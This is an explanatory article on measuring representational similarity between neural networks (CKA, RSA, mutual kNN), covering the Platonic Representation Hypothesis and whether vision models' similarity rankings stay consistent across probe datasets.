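# Do model similarity rankings hold across probe datasets?

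## What does it mean to say that two models are similar?

Representational similarity measures how alike two neural networks are in their internal activity instead of their answers. A researcher feeds both networks the same inputs, records the activations each input produces, and computes a score for how similarly the two networks arrange those inputs. The set of inputs is called the probe dataset, or stimulus set. Neuroscientists used the approach before machine-learning researchers did. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons between brains and computational models, between individuals, and between species among the approach's uses.

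Machine learning researchers instead use it to ask whether networks that differ in design, training data and purpose come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argued that they increasingly do. Its two main experiments each used one probe dataset, so they don't show whether other inputs would give the same result. That depends on the data and on whether the result is a score, a ranking or a trend, since each can hold or fail separately.

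### From an input to a vector

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list, or vector, that a layer outputs is the model's representation of the picture at that layer. Near the end of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this vector has 2,048 numbers. Stacking the vectors for *n* pictures gives a matrix with *n* rows and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices, computed from the same inputs, and returns a number.

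The information in the vector depends partly on the training objective. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, sort 64 vision models into three groups by objective, and each group contains a ResNet-50. The plain ResNet-50 is a supervised model, which learned to assign each photograph in ImageNet-1k to one of 1,000 labelled categories. The SimCLR ResNet-50 is self-supervised. It learned from the same photographs without their labels, by producing similar vectors for two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar vectors for copies of different photographs. The OpenCLIP ResNet-50 is an image–text model, which learned to place a picture's vector close to the one a companion text network computes for its caption. Besides having a different objective, it learned from far more data than the other two, some 400 million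 image–text pairs.

Two models' vectors for the same picture can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because a neuron's position in the list is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, so if neuron 17 responds to fur in one network, a different neuron, or a combination of several, may do so in another. The vectors may also have different numbers of entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make the point algebraically in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If the activations $X$ are multiplied by any invertible matrix $A$, and the following layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}$, the activations change but the network's output doesn't, because $(XA)(A^{-1}W)=XW$.

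The arrangement of the inputs is a better basis for comparison than their coordinates, because rotating all the vectors together changes the coordinates but not the distance between any two pictures. Kornblith and colleagues therefore measure the similarity between every pair of examples within each network, then compare the two resulting tables. For *n* examples, both tables are *n* by *n*, however wide the networks are.

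A similarity score that ignores every invertible transformation ignores too much, even though the next layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such a score gives the same value for every representation of full rank. With 1,000 pictures and 2,048 neurons, it could no longer tell networks apart. The score they prefer ignores only rotations, reflections, shifts of the whole cloud and uniform changes of scale.

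### Three scores

That score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' matrices for the same inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The table $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

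$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Every pair of inputs enters the sum, but pairs with large inner products dominate it, so linear CKA mostly reflects coarse, global structure. It can stay high even when two models differ in which of a hundred terrier images they place closest together. To capture these finer differences, a researcher can replace the inner product with an RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $\sigma$ is small, the kernel's value falls off quickly with distance, so near pairs count for more.

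Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, also starts from a table for each model, this time usually of distances. Each table is symmetric, so the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal contain everything. Write them out as a list $v$ and correlate the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big)$$

RSA commonly uses Spearman's rank correlation for $\rho$, which keeps only the order of the distances and ignores their sizes. RSA also ignores rotation if it uses Euclidean distance, which rotation does not change. Klabunde and colleagues describe the original version in neuroscience as filling the tables with Pearson correlations between activation vectors, which rotation can change.

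Mutual kNN discards more. For each input *i*, find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other inputs, once in each model. Call the two sets $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the sets have in common:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The order of the neighbours within a set plays no part, and neither does anything outside the *k* nearest. (A related score, Jaccard similarity, divides by the size of the union instead of by *k*. If two sets of two share one member, mutual kNN gives 1/2 and Jaccard 1/3.)

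For example, suppose two models, *f* and *g*, each produce one number for each of five pictures. The distance between two pictures under either model is then the difference between their numbers. Let *k* be 2.

| Picture | Value in *f* | Value in *g* | Two nearest in *f* | Two nearest in *g* | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 0 | 2 | wolf, cat | wolf, truck | 1 |
| wolf | 1 | 0 | beagle, cat | beagle, truck | 1 |
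| cat | 3 | 6 | wolf, beagle | truck, beagle | 1 |
| bus | 7 | 11 | truck, cat | cat, truck | 2 |
| truck | 9 | 5 | bus, cat | cat, beagle | 1 |

The shared counts, each divided by 2, add up to 3, and the average over five pictures is 0.6. This is only 0.1 above chance, because two neighbours picked at random from the four other pictures would overlap by half on average. The chance level shrinks as the dataset grows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give it as *k/n*, which is a good approximation for large sets. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.0098.

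Now we replace the truck with a tram, which *f* also places at 9 but *g* places at 13. This changes the probe set but neither model. In *g*, the two vehicles are now close together and away from the animals. Nine of the ten neighbours match, so mutual kNN rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Linear CKA, which equals the squared correlation for one-number representations, rises from 0.46 to 0.94.

### The third argument

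A similarity score $s(f,g;D)$ is therefore a function of two models and a probe dataset. In the formulas above, the dataset is only implicit in $X$ and $Y$. Ciernik and colleagues make it explicit by noting that each matrix of representations belongs to one combination of model and dataset. They warn that two vision models might, for example, agree closely about raccoons and hardly at all about sunflowers.

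People often leave out the dataset when they describe similarity, so "these two models have a CKA of 0.8 on this dataset" becomes "these two models are similar". Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, warned that measured alignment can depend dramatically on the data, and that a result from too restricted a dataset may not generalise. Such a result can make models look more similar than they are, as well as less. Golan and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, point out that quite different networks often arrange typical stimulus sets in similar ways, and that a given set is not guaranteed to reveal the differences between them.

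Some work does report which probe dataset each similarity score comes from. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers 23 language models and gives separate CKA scores for four probe datasets: general text from WikiText, two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and the TruthfulQA questions. On WikiText, the scores range from 0.106, for two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, to 0.92. The study finds that models from the same family tend to be more similar than models from different families, but the Gemma 3 score shows that similarity can't be reliably inferred from family alone.

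A researcher also has to choose a layer and a similarity score, but can fix both once and use them in every comparison. The probe dataset is harder to choose, because people usually want to make claims about images or texts in general, and any dataset is only a sample of them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known claim of this kind, that networks with different architectures, objectives and training data, even different modalities such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they converge more with scale. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world, which a good enough learner should be able to recover from either. Huh, Cheung and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. As a network has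 to perform more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Deep networks are also biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world made of discrete events. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under some smoothness conditions, Huh and colleagues show, the best such model has inner products of the form

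$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

where $P(x_a\mid x_b)$ is the probability of observing $x_a$ near $x_b$. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would have it. If every picture corresponds to exactly one event and every sentence does too, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences, and so both models arrive at the same table of inner products. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof strictly holds only when nothing gets lost. The proof also concerns all events at once, whereas an experiment has to choose some.

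Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other on 1,000 validation images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. The models were 17 vision transformers, one ResNet-50 with random weights, and 60 ResNets trained with contrastive learning, many of them on synthetic images. Huh and colleagues measured similarity using mutual kNN with *k* = 10. They measured competence separately, by counting how many of the 19 classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) each model solved. A model solved a task if it reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by competence and averaged the similarity within each group. In groups that solved more tasks, the models' representations were more similar to one another.

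Comparing a vision model with a language model requires paired data, because the two cannot receive the same input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with their captions from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset, a sample now often called WIT-1024. The image goes to the vision model and the caption to the language model. For each item, the score is the number of its ten nearest images whose captions are also among its ten nearest captions (again, *k* = 10). The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained with several objectives. They included DINOv2, a self-supervised model, and CLIP, an image–text model.

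Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors over all the tokens of the caption; the last token alone gave no strong signal. They scored every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest value, so each reported score reflects the best-matching pair of layers. They found that alignment with vision models rose roughly linearly with language-modelling performance, measured on four million tokens of web text.

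The top score was 0.16, meaning that the best-aligned pair shared on average 1.6 neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1. That is well above chance but far from 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even within one modality. They switched to nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes an orange and Bill Gates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour score. The original appendix gives the hypothesis somewhat more support, because the vision–language trend gradually becomes clearer as the neighbourhood shrinks. Still, the trend depends on the score as well as the data,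 and Koepke and colleagues observe that papers citing the hypothesis typically omit the experimental choices.

### Score, ranking and trend

If someone repeats such a measurement on a second dataset and reports that the result held up, they could mean any of three things. The invented scores below show how these differ. Each row is a pair of models, and A, B and C are probe datasets.

| Pair | A | B | C |
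|---|---|---|---|
| first weak pair | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| second weak pair | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| first strong pair | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| second strong pair | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The **score** of a pair is stable if $s(f,g;A)$ is close to $s(f,g;B)$. The scores here are not stable, since every value drops by a factor of about ten from A to B. The score needs to be stable if we want to report it for two models without naming the data.

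The **ranking** of pairs is stable if the pairs that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other. From A to B, every score changes but the ranking stays the same. From A to C, no score changes by more than 0.10, but the pairs trade places within each half of the table. Anyone who uses a single dataset to pick out a group of similar models depends on the ranking. Ciernik and colleagues test this second kind of stability with a correlation over model pairs.

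The **trend** is the relation between similarity and capability. Here, strong models are more alike than weak ones on all three datasets. The trend can persist when the ranking changes, as it does in C. Whether the trend can change while the ranking stays the same depends on how researchers measure capability. If they measure it once, on a fixed benchmark, as Huh and colleagues did with VTAB, then an unchanged ranking of pairs guarantees an unchanged rank correlation with capability. If they measure accuracy separately on each probe dataset, the trend can disappear even when the ranking doesn't change.

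The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is primarily a claim about the trend toward convergence, so an unstable similarity ranking would not refute it. If models converged fully, they would all score 1 with each other on any data, and there would be no ranking left. A stable ranking would not confirm the hypothesis either, because models could keep the same relative positions on every dataset without becoming more similar. Koepke and colleagues later tested the vision–language trend itself on far larger sets of images and captions.

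## How is the stability of a similarity ranking measured?

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues measure how well similarity rankings from two probe datasets agree by correlating the scores that the same model pairs receive on each dataset. They call this agreement similarity consistency.

### From images to a correlation

Ciernik and colleagues start with a single dataset (A), resize its images, crop them to 224 by 224 pixels and extract every model's representations. For supervised models, they usually use the layer just before the classification output. For self-supervised models they use the average pooling layer, and for image–text models the output of the image encoder. They scale every vector to length 1 and cap large datasets at 10,000 images, which is enough for linear CKA values to stabilize.

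They then compute linear CKA for every pair of models and stack the values in a vector. If $\Theta$ and $\Phi$ are two sets of models and $Z_A^f$ is the matrix of model *f*'s vectors for dataset A, the similarity vector is

$$s_{(A,\Theta,\Phi)}=\big(\mathrm{CKA}(Z_A^{f},Z_A^{g})\;\big|\;f\in\Theta,\;g\in\Phi,\;f\neq g\big)$$

with each pair of models entered once. Dataset B gets a vector of its own, with the pairs in the same order, so that the seventeenth entry of both vectors belongs to the same two models. In a scatter plot, each model pair is then a point, with its similarity on A along one axis and its similarity on B along the other. The Pearson correlation of the two vectors measures how close these points lie to a rising straight line:

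$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of pair *i* on the two datasets, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over all pairs.

One such correlation covers only two datasets, so Ciernik and colleagues repeat the calculation for every pair of datasets in their collection $\mathcal{D}$ and study the whole distribution:

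$$R(\Theta,\Phi)=\big\{\rho\big(s_{(A,\Theta,\Phi)},\,s_{(B,\Theta,\Phi)}\big)\;\big|\;A,B\in\mathcal{D},\;A\neq B\big\}$$

They describe the spread of this distribution as the indicator of consistency, but its centre matters at least as much. If every correlation were 0.2, the spread would be zero and the rankings would still be unstable. They order the groups of models by median in their plots.

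### The models and how they are grouped

Ciernik and colleagues compare 64 vision models, which gives 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. All the models are general-purpose networks trained on at least as much data as ImageNet-1k contains. The researchers exclude models trained on specialised or synthetic images. Model sizes range from about 12 million to about 1.4 billion parameters.

Ciernik and colleagues sort the models by training objective, architecture, size and training data. There are 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image–text models. Of these, 40 are transformers and 24 are convolutional networks. Half of the models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and ten have more than 400 million. 37 models were trained on ImageNet-1k and nine on the larger ImageNet-21k, in some cases combined with ImageNet-1k. Another eleven were trained on collections of 142 to 700 million images, and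 seven on billions of image–text pairs. These attributes overlap. For example, all nine ImageNet-21k models are supervised, and no image–text model was trained on either version of ImageNet.

To study one kind of model, we only have to choose $\Theta$ and $\Phi$ accordingly. If both are the set of self-supervised models, the similarity vector contains only pairs of self-supervised models. If one is the image–text set and the other the supervised set, every pair has one model of each kind. The three objectives therefore divide the 2,016 pairs into six groups:

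| Objectives of the two models | Model pairs |
|---|---|
| image–text, image–text | 91 |
| self-supervised, self-supervised | 190 |
| supervised, supervised | 435 |
| image–text, self-supervised | 280 |
| image–text, supervised | 420 |
| self-supervised, supervised | 600 |

Each group has its own distribution of correlations over the same pairs of datasets. The groups differ in size and may also differ in the range of their similarities, which by itself affects a correlation.

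A set can also contain a single model. Ciernik and colleagues choose six of these anchor models, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each objective, and compare each one with groups of models. If the anchor is the SimCLR ResNet-50 and the other set is the supervised models, the vector has 30 entries, and the correlation shows whether the supervised models most similar to the anchor on one dataset are also the most similar to it on another. Because the anchors for all three objectives use the same two architectures, this comparison separates the effect of the objective from the effects of architecture and size better than comparisons between large groups do.

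### The datasets

The 23 datasets make 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 dataset pairs. Twenty of the datasets come from a benchmark for CLIP models, and three from Breeds, a collection that regroups ImageNet classes into broader categories. Ciernik and colleagues use VTAB's division of images into natural, specialised and structured, and further split the natural image datasets into those that cover many kinds of object and those that cover one.

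| Category | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Natural, multi-domain (10) | ImageNet-1k, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, Country-211, STL-10, Pascal VOC 2007, Entity-30, Living-17, NonLiving-26 |
| Natural, single-domain (6) | Cars, FGVC Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, GTSRB (traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers) |
| Specialised (4) | Diabetic Retinopathy, PatchCamelyon (tissue samples), EuroSAT and RESISC45 (views from above) |
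| Structured (3) | FER2013 (facial expressions), DTD (textures), Dmlab (a simulated 3D environment) |

This mix of datasets affects the distribution. Of the 253 dataset pairs, 120 compare one set of natural images with another, and only three compare two structured sets. Entity-30, Living-17 and NonLiving-26 also draw on ImageNet, so a ranking that carries over from ImageNet-1k to one of them is weaker evidence of stability than one that carries over to tissue samples. A different selection of 23 datasets could change the median even with the same models.

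### A worked example

Suppose we have four models, P, Q, R and S, and therefore six pairs. Their invented CKA scores on three datasets are as follows.

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| PR | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| PS | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| QR | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| QS | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| RS | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each score on B is the corresponding score on A minus 0.20. The Pearson correlation between A and B is exactly 1, because the formula uses only each score's difference from the average, and subtracting the same amount from every score leaves those differences unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change the correlation either. Similarity consistency can therefore be perfect even when the scores are not stable.

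The Pearson correlation between A and C is 0.65, but Spearman's rank correlation is 0.93. The two differ because of PQ and RS. PQ's score falls by 0.30 and RS's rises by 0.10, and because these pairs have the highest scores, they strongly affect the Pearson correlation. The other four pairs alone correlate at 0.94. The ranks change much less. PQ and RS swap first and second place, PR and QR become tied, and PS and QS keep their ranks.

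Pearson correlation can also be higher than Spearman correlation. In the earlier invented table, the two weak pairs swapped ranks between datasets A and C, and so did the two strong pairs. Spearman correlation is 0.60, but Pearson is 0.89 because the large gap between weak and strong pairs remained. Pearson correlation therefore does not strictly measure ranking, although Ciernik and colleagues interpret it as showing whether the order of similarities carries over.

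Whether Pearson or rank correlation is better depends on what we want to count as a change. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations for comparing tables of distances between stimuli, because they see no general reason to expect a linear relation between a brain's distances and a model's. CKA scores on two datasets needn't be linearly related either, particularly near the upper limit of 1. However, rank correlations give full weight to trivial differences. If hundreds of model pairs score between 0.50 and 0.52, their order may be mostly noise, and Pearson correlation rightly gives it little weight. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which correlates similarity matrices from different language models, reports both coefficients. Reporting both would be sensible here too, since a large gap between them suggests that a few extreme pairs, or a few widely separated clusters, largely determine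 the result.

Neither coefficient shows whether the same pair is most similar on both datasets. The most similar pair is PQ on A and RS on C, yet Spearman's correlation is 0.93. With more pairs, the top pair affects the correlation even less. If the most similar of 2,016 pairs on one dataset came last on another, and all the others kept their order, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.997. Using a similarity ranking to find the two most interchangeable models therefore requires checking the top of the list directly.

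However, every model in the example has the same closest partner on datasets A and C. P and Q are still closest to each other, as are R and S. The only reversal is between PQ and RS, which have no model in common. So we would choose Q as a substitute for P on either dataset, and only the most similar pair overall changes.

Leaving out each model's comparison with itself is also important, because a model's CKA with itself is 1 on any dataset. Including the four self-comparisons in the example would raise the Pearson correlation between A and C from 0.65 to 0.92. *NeuroRA*, a Python toolbox for comparing neural data, discards the diagonal of each matrix for this reason.

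### 2,016 pairs are not 2,016 observations

A correlation over 2,016 points is less precise than it looks, because the points are pairs drawn from only 64 models. Each model appears in 63 pairs, so any given pair shares a model with 124 others. If one network responds unusually to tissue samples, all 63 of its similarities can shift together, and those 63 points then reflect a single fact about one model.

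Many of the models are also closely related. The supervised group includes five EfficientNets, four BEiT models, four DeiT-3 models and four Swin transformers. Twelve of the 14 image–text models come from the OpenCLIP collection, including three with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different training data. The self-supervised group includes five DINO and four DINOv2 models. Suppose we add to the example a near-copy of P, called P′. We gain four pairs, but three of them (P′Q, P′R and P′S) nearly repeat scores we already had, and the fourth (PP′) is close to 1 on every dataset. The number of points rises from six to ten with hardly any new information. Real models in the same family aren't exact copies, but to the extent that they resemble each other, even 64 overstates the number of independent cases.

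This doesn't make the correlation wrong as a description of these 64 models, but it matters when we ask whether the correlation could be due to chance or what it would be for other models. In the example, a standard significance test would treat the six pairs as independent and give the correlation of 0.65 a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, meaning that unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly about 8% of the time. A permutation test preserves the structure of the data by shuffling the names of the models instead of the individual scores. There are 24 ways to assign the names P, Q, R and S to the models on dataset C, and five of them, including the original, give a correlation of at least 0.65. This gives a p-value of 5/24, or about 0.21, so the evidence is much weaker than the standard test suggests.

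Researchers who compare brain activity face the same difficulty, with stimuli in place of models. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* gives the reason: each similarity depends on two response patterns, and each of those patterns also helps to determine all its other similarities. The study therefore builds its null distribution from 10,000 random shufflings of the labels. Another remedy is a regression with a separate term for each model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* rejects simple regression and Pearson tests for its pairs of language models, partly because each model appears in several pairs. To predict how well models *i* and *j* do in a game together, it fits

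$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ absorb whatever is peculiar to either model, so that a single very capable network can't produce the apparent effect of similarity by itself. The same regression could predict a pair's similarity on dataset B from its similarity on dataset A.

Shuffling the names tests whether two rankings are related at all, and for most sets of natural images they almost certainly are. It can't show that one group of models is more consistent than another, because it assumes that neither group's rankings carry over. Nili and colleagues make the corresponding point about brain data. To compare groups of results there, they resample the subjects or the stimuli with replacement, though they warn that this basic bootstrap is slightly optimistic. The equivalent here would be to resample whole models, or better, whole families,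 and recompute the correlations each time. For the image–text group, that would mean drawing from 14 models, most of them CLIP variants, and the resulting uncertainty could be far larger than if their 91 pairs were treated as independent.

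## Do the same model pairs look most similar on every dataset?

Model pairs that look more similar on one dataset generally look more similar on others, though there are many exceptions. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues measured the linear CKA of 2,016 pairs of vision models on 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between every two datasets. The 253 correlations average 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across dataset pairs.

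Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, which is 57% for the average correlation of 0.756. If we use a straight line to predict each model pair's score on one dataset from its score on another, about 43% of the variance therefore remains unexplained. The unexplained share is 60% for two datasets whose correlation is one standard deviation below average (0.632), and 23% for two whose correlation is one standard deviation above (0.880).

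The 43% can make the rankings sound less stable than they are, because effects specific to each dataset add to the error when one dataset's scores are used to predict the other's. Suppose every score is the sum of a lasting part, which belongs to the model pair, and an independent part, which is specific to that pair on that dataset. If the variances are the same on both datasets, the correlation between their scores equals the lasting part's share of the variance. About 76% of the variance between model pairs on any one dataset would then be lasting, and 24% would be specific to the dataset.

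If the scores on two datasets followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.756, two model pairs picked at random would rank in the same order on both about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. But only about half of the most similar tenth of pairs on one dataset would also be in the most similar tenth on the other. These figures are rough because real CKA scores don't follow this distribution exactly. Image–text models, for example, form a cluster of generally high scores. Still, a good part of any shortlist of similar models drawn up on one dataset will probably change on the next.

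### Scores change more than the order

Ciernik and colleagues describe the ordering of similarities as "largely consistent across datasets", but they write in their conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". The two statements are compatible if the second is about the scores, not their ordering. That reading fits their argument, because they show that scores vary a lot between datasets and conclude that similarities are not directly transferable before asking whether relative similarities are more consistent.

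If every pair's similarity score drops by the same amount on a dataset, the ranking doesn't change. A pair's scores can therefore vary widely across the 23 datasets while its rank stays roughly the same.

Random sampling of images doesn't explain much of this variation, at least on large datasets. Ciernik and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of 10,000 images from ImageNet-1k and computed linear CKA on each subset for every pair of six representative models. The scores were stable across subsets. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel was somewhat less stable, even with 30,000 images per subset.

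The overall correlation also hides differences between groups of models. If image–text models are more alike than other models on nearly every dataset, this gap raises the correlation even if the pairs within each group change rank. Pairs of self-supervised models keep their relative similarities best across datasets, while pairs of one image–text and one supervised model keep them worst. So "rarely transfer" is too strong for the ranking of all 2,016 pairs, but it is more accurate for some groups of models on some datasets.

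### Pairs of middling similarity vary most

For each model pair, Ciernik and colleagues also computed the mean and standard deviation of its CKA scores over all the datasets. When they plotted the standard deviation against the mean, the points formed an upside-down U. Scores vary little from dataset to dataset for pairs with a very low or very high mean, and most for pairs in between. If two models are nearly identical on average, we can expect them to look alike on a new dataset too, but we can predict much less about a pair that averages 0.5.

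Some of this could arise simply because CKA is bounded between 0 and 1. A pair can only average 0.95 if nearly all of its scores are high. If a pair's scores have mean $\mu$, their standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Plotted against the mean, this limit is itself an upside-down U, which peaks at 0.50 for a mean of 0.5 and falls to 0.22 for a mean of 0.95.

Ciernik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after applying arccos and tan to the scores, both of which stretch the upper end of the scale. Under arccos, a step from 0.90 to 0.95 becomes 7.6 degrees, while a step from 0.50 to 0.55 becomes only 3.4 degrees. If very similar pairs appeared stable only because their scores were crowded together below 1, the pattern should have weakened, but it became more pronounced under both functions.

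This is good evidence that the upper bound isn't responsible. It doesn't rule out a similar effect at the lower bound, because neither function stretches the scale near 0. Under arccos, a step from 0 to 0.05 becomes 2.9 degrees, which is less than the same step in the middle of the scale. This alone makes the least similar pairs look more stable than pairs in the middle. A function that stretches both ends, such as $\log(s/(1-s))$, would be a better test of the left half of the curve.

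The choice of similarity measure is another possible cause. Ciernik and colleagues averaged each pair's scores over the datasets and found that the averages from linear CKA correlate strongly with those from CKA with a narrow RBF kernel and from RSA. They take this as confirmation that mid-range similarities vary under all three measures. But a correlation between averages shows only that the measures tend to give the same pairs high scores overall. It doesn't show whether each measure's scores vary in the same way from one dataset to the next.

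A more direct comparison in their appendix, where they correlated the similarity consistency values themselves across many combinations of model groups and datasets, gives a weaker result. The values from linear CKA correlate strongly with those from a fairly wide RBF kernel, much less with those from a narrow one, and moderately with those from RSA. So two datasets that produce matching rankings under one measure may match less well under another.

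### Which datasets agree

The average of 0.756 combines dataset pairs that agree closely with others that hardly agree. Ciernik and colleagues found the highest correlations among natural multi-domain datasets and lower ones between these and the specialised datasets. A ranking from Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, carries over well to STL-10, which contains common animals and vehicles, but much less well to microscope images of tissue.

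FGVC Aircraft (photographs of aircraft), Diabetic Retinopathy (images of the retina) and PatchCamelyon (tissue samples) agree with almost none of the other datasets. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the unusual visual structure of these images, and add that this structure differs between medical fields. One medical dataset is therefore not necessarily a good substitute for another.

Whether a dataset's images are natural or specialised doesn't fully predict whether it agrees with other datasets. FGVC Aircraft consists of ordinary photographs, yet it is among the datasets that don't agree. The number of domains a dataset covers doesn't fully predict agreement either. Pets covers only cats and dogs, but Ciernik and colleagues list it with Caltech-101, STL-10 and the Breeds datasets as an example of the natural objects and scenes that probably explain high agreement.

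ImageNet-1k is a milder exception. Its ranking differs noticeably from those of several other datasets, particularly CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small images. The two CIFAR rankings are especially similar to each other, and Ciernik and colleagues suggest that the images' low resolution may contribute to this. All three datasets are natural and multi-domain, so rankings can differ even within the most consistent category. This matters because ImageNet-1k is an obvious choice for comparing vision models on a single dataset.

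The three datasets that agree with few others can lower the overall average considerably, because 63 of the 253 dataset pairs (a quarter) include at least one of them. If the correlations for those 63 pairs averaged 0.60, for example, the other 190 would average 0.81.

The similarity matrices also show whole groups of models becoming more or less alike from one dataset to another. Ciernik and colleagues arranged the 64 models so that those with similar average scores were next to each other, and then looked at the resulting blocks on individual datasets:

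- One block, made up of image–text models, is most alike on natural images.
- A block of self-supervised models is most alike on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, and on PatchCamelyon.
- A block of mostly supervised models depends most on the dataset. These models are very similar on Pets but not on ImageNet-1k.

A researcher who compared the models in the supervised block only on Pets would probably conclude that they had learned nearly the same representation, even though the ImageNet-1k results suggest that they learned quite different ones. Both datasets contain ordinary photographs, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect that the Pets result was unusual.

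### Earlier evidence on shifted inputs

Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in an earlier workshop paper, *Wild Comparisons*. They compared the same models on data from outside the training distribution and on data covering only a small part of it, such as a single class. The similarity between two models changed in both cases, but relative similarities changed little "for reasonable datasets". Brown and colleagues concluded that similarity measures are a promising tool for analysing models in real use.

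Both studies find that scores change more than the order does. They differ mainly in how much the order changes, for at least two possible reasons. One is the range of data. If photographs count as reasonable datasets and retinal images don't, Brown and colleagues' finding is close to what Ciernik and colleagues found among natural multi-domain datasets. But "reasonable" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a dataset only counted as reasonable when it preserved the ranking, the claim that reasonable datasets preserve the ranking would be true of any set of models.

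The other reason is the type of comparison. Brown and colleagues give the example that model A is more similar to B than C is, where both similarities involve B. In a ranking of all pairs, most comparisons involve four different models, such as whether A and B are more alike than C and D. If B behaves oddly on some dataset, its similarities to A and to C may both fall but stay in the same order, while the similarity of A and B would still fall relative to that of C and D. Ranking models by their similarity to one model can therefore give more stable results than ranking all pairs. Ciernik and colleagues also point out that the earlier work covered only a few models.

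Ciernik and colleagues cite work by Baek and colleagues (2022), who studied how often pairs of ImageNet classifiers give the same answer. The ranking of pairs by this agreement carried over to data from outside the training distribution. This makes a stable ranking of representations more plausible but doesn't establish it, because two networks can give the same answers while representing the inputs differently.

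### Text models

There is much less evidence for text. Ciernik and colleagues correlated the similarities of dozens of vision models across many datasets, but no study found to date does the same for language models. Several smaller studies compare models on more than one kind of text, and each answers part of the question.

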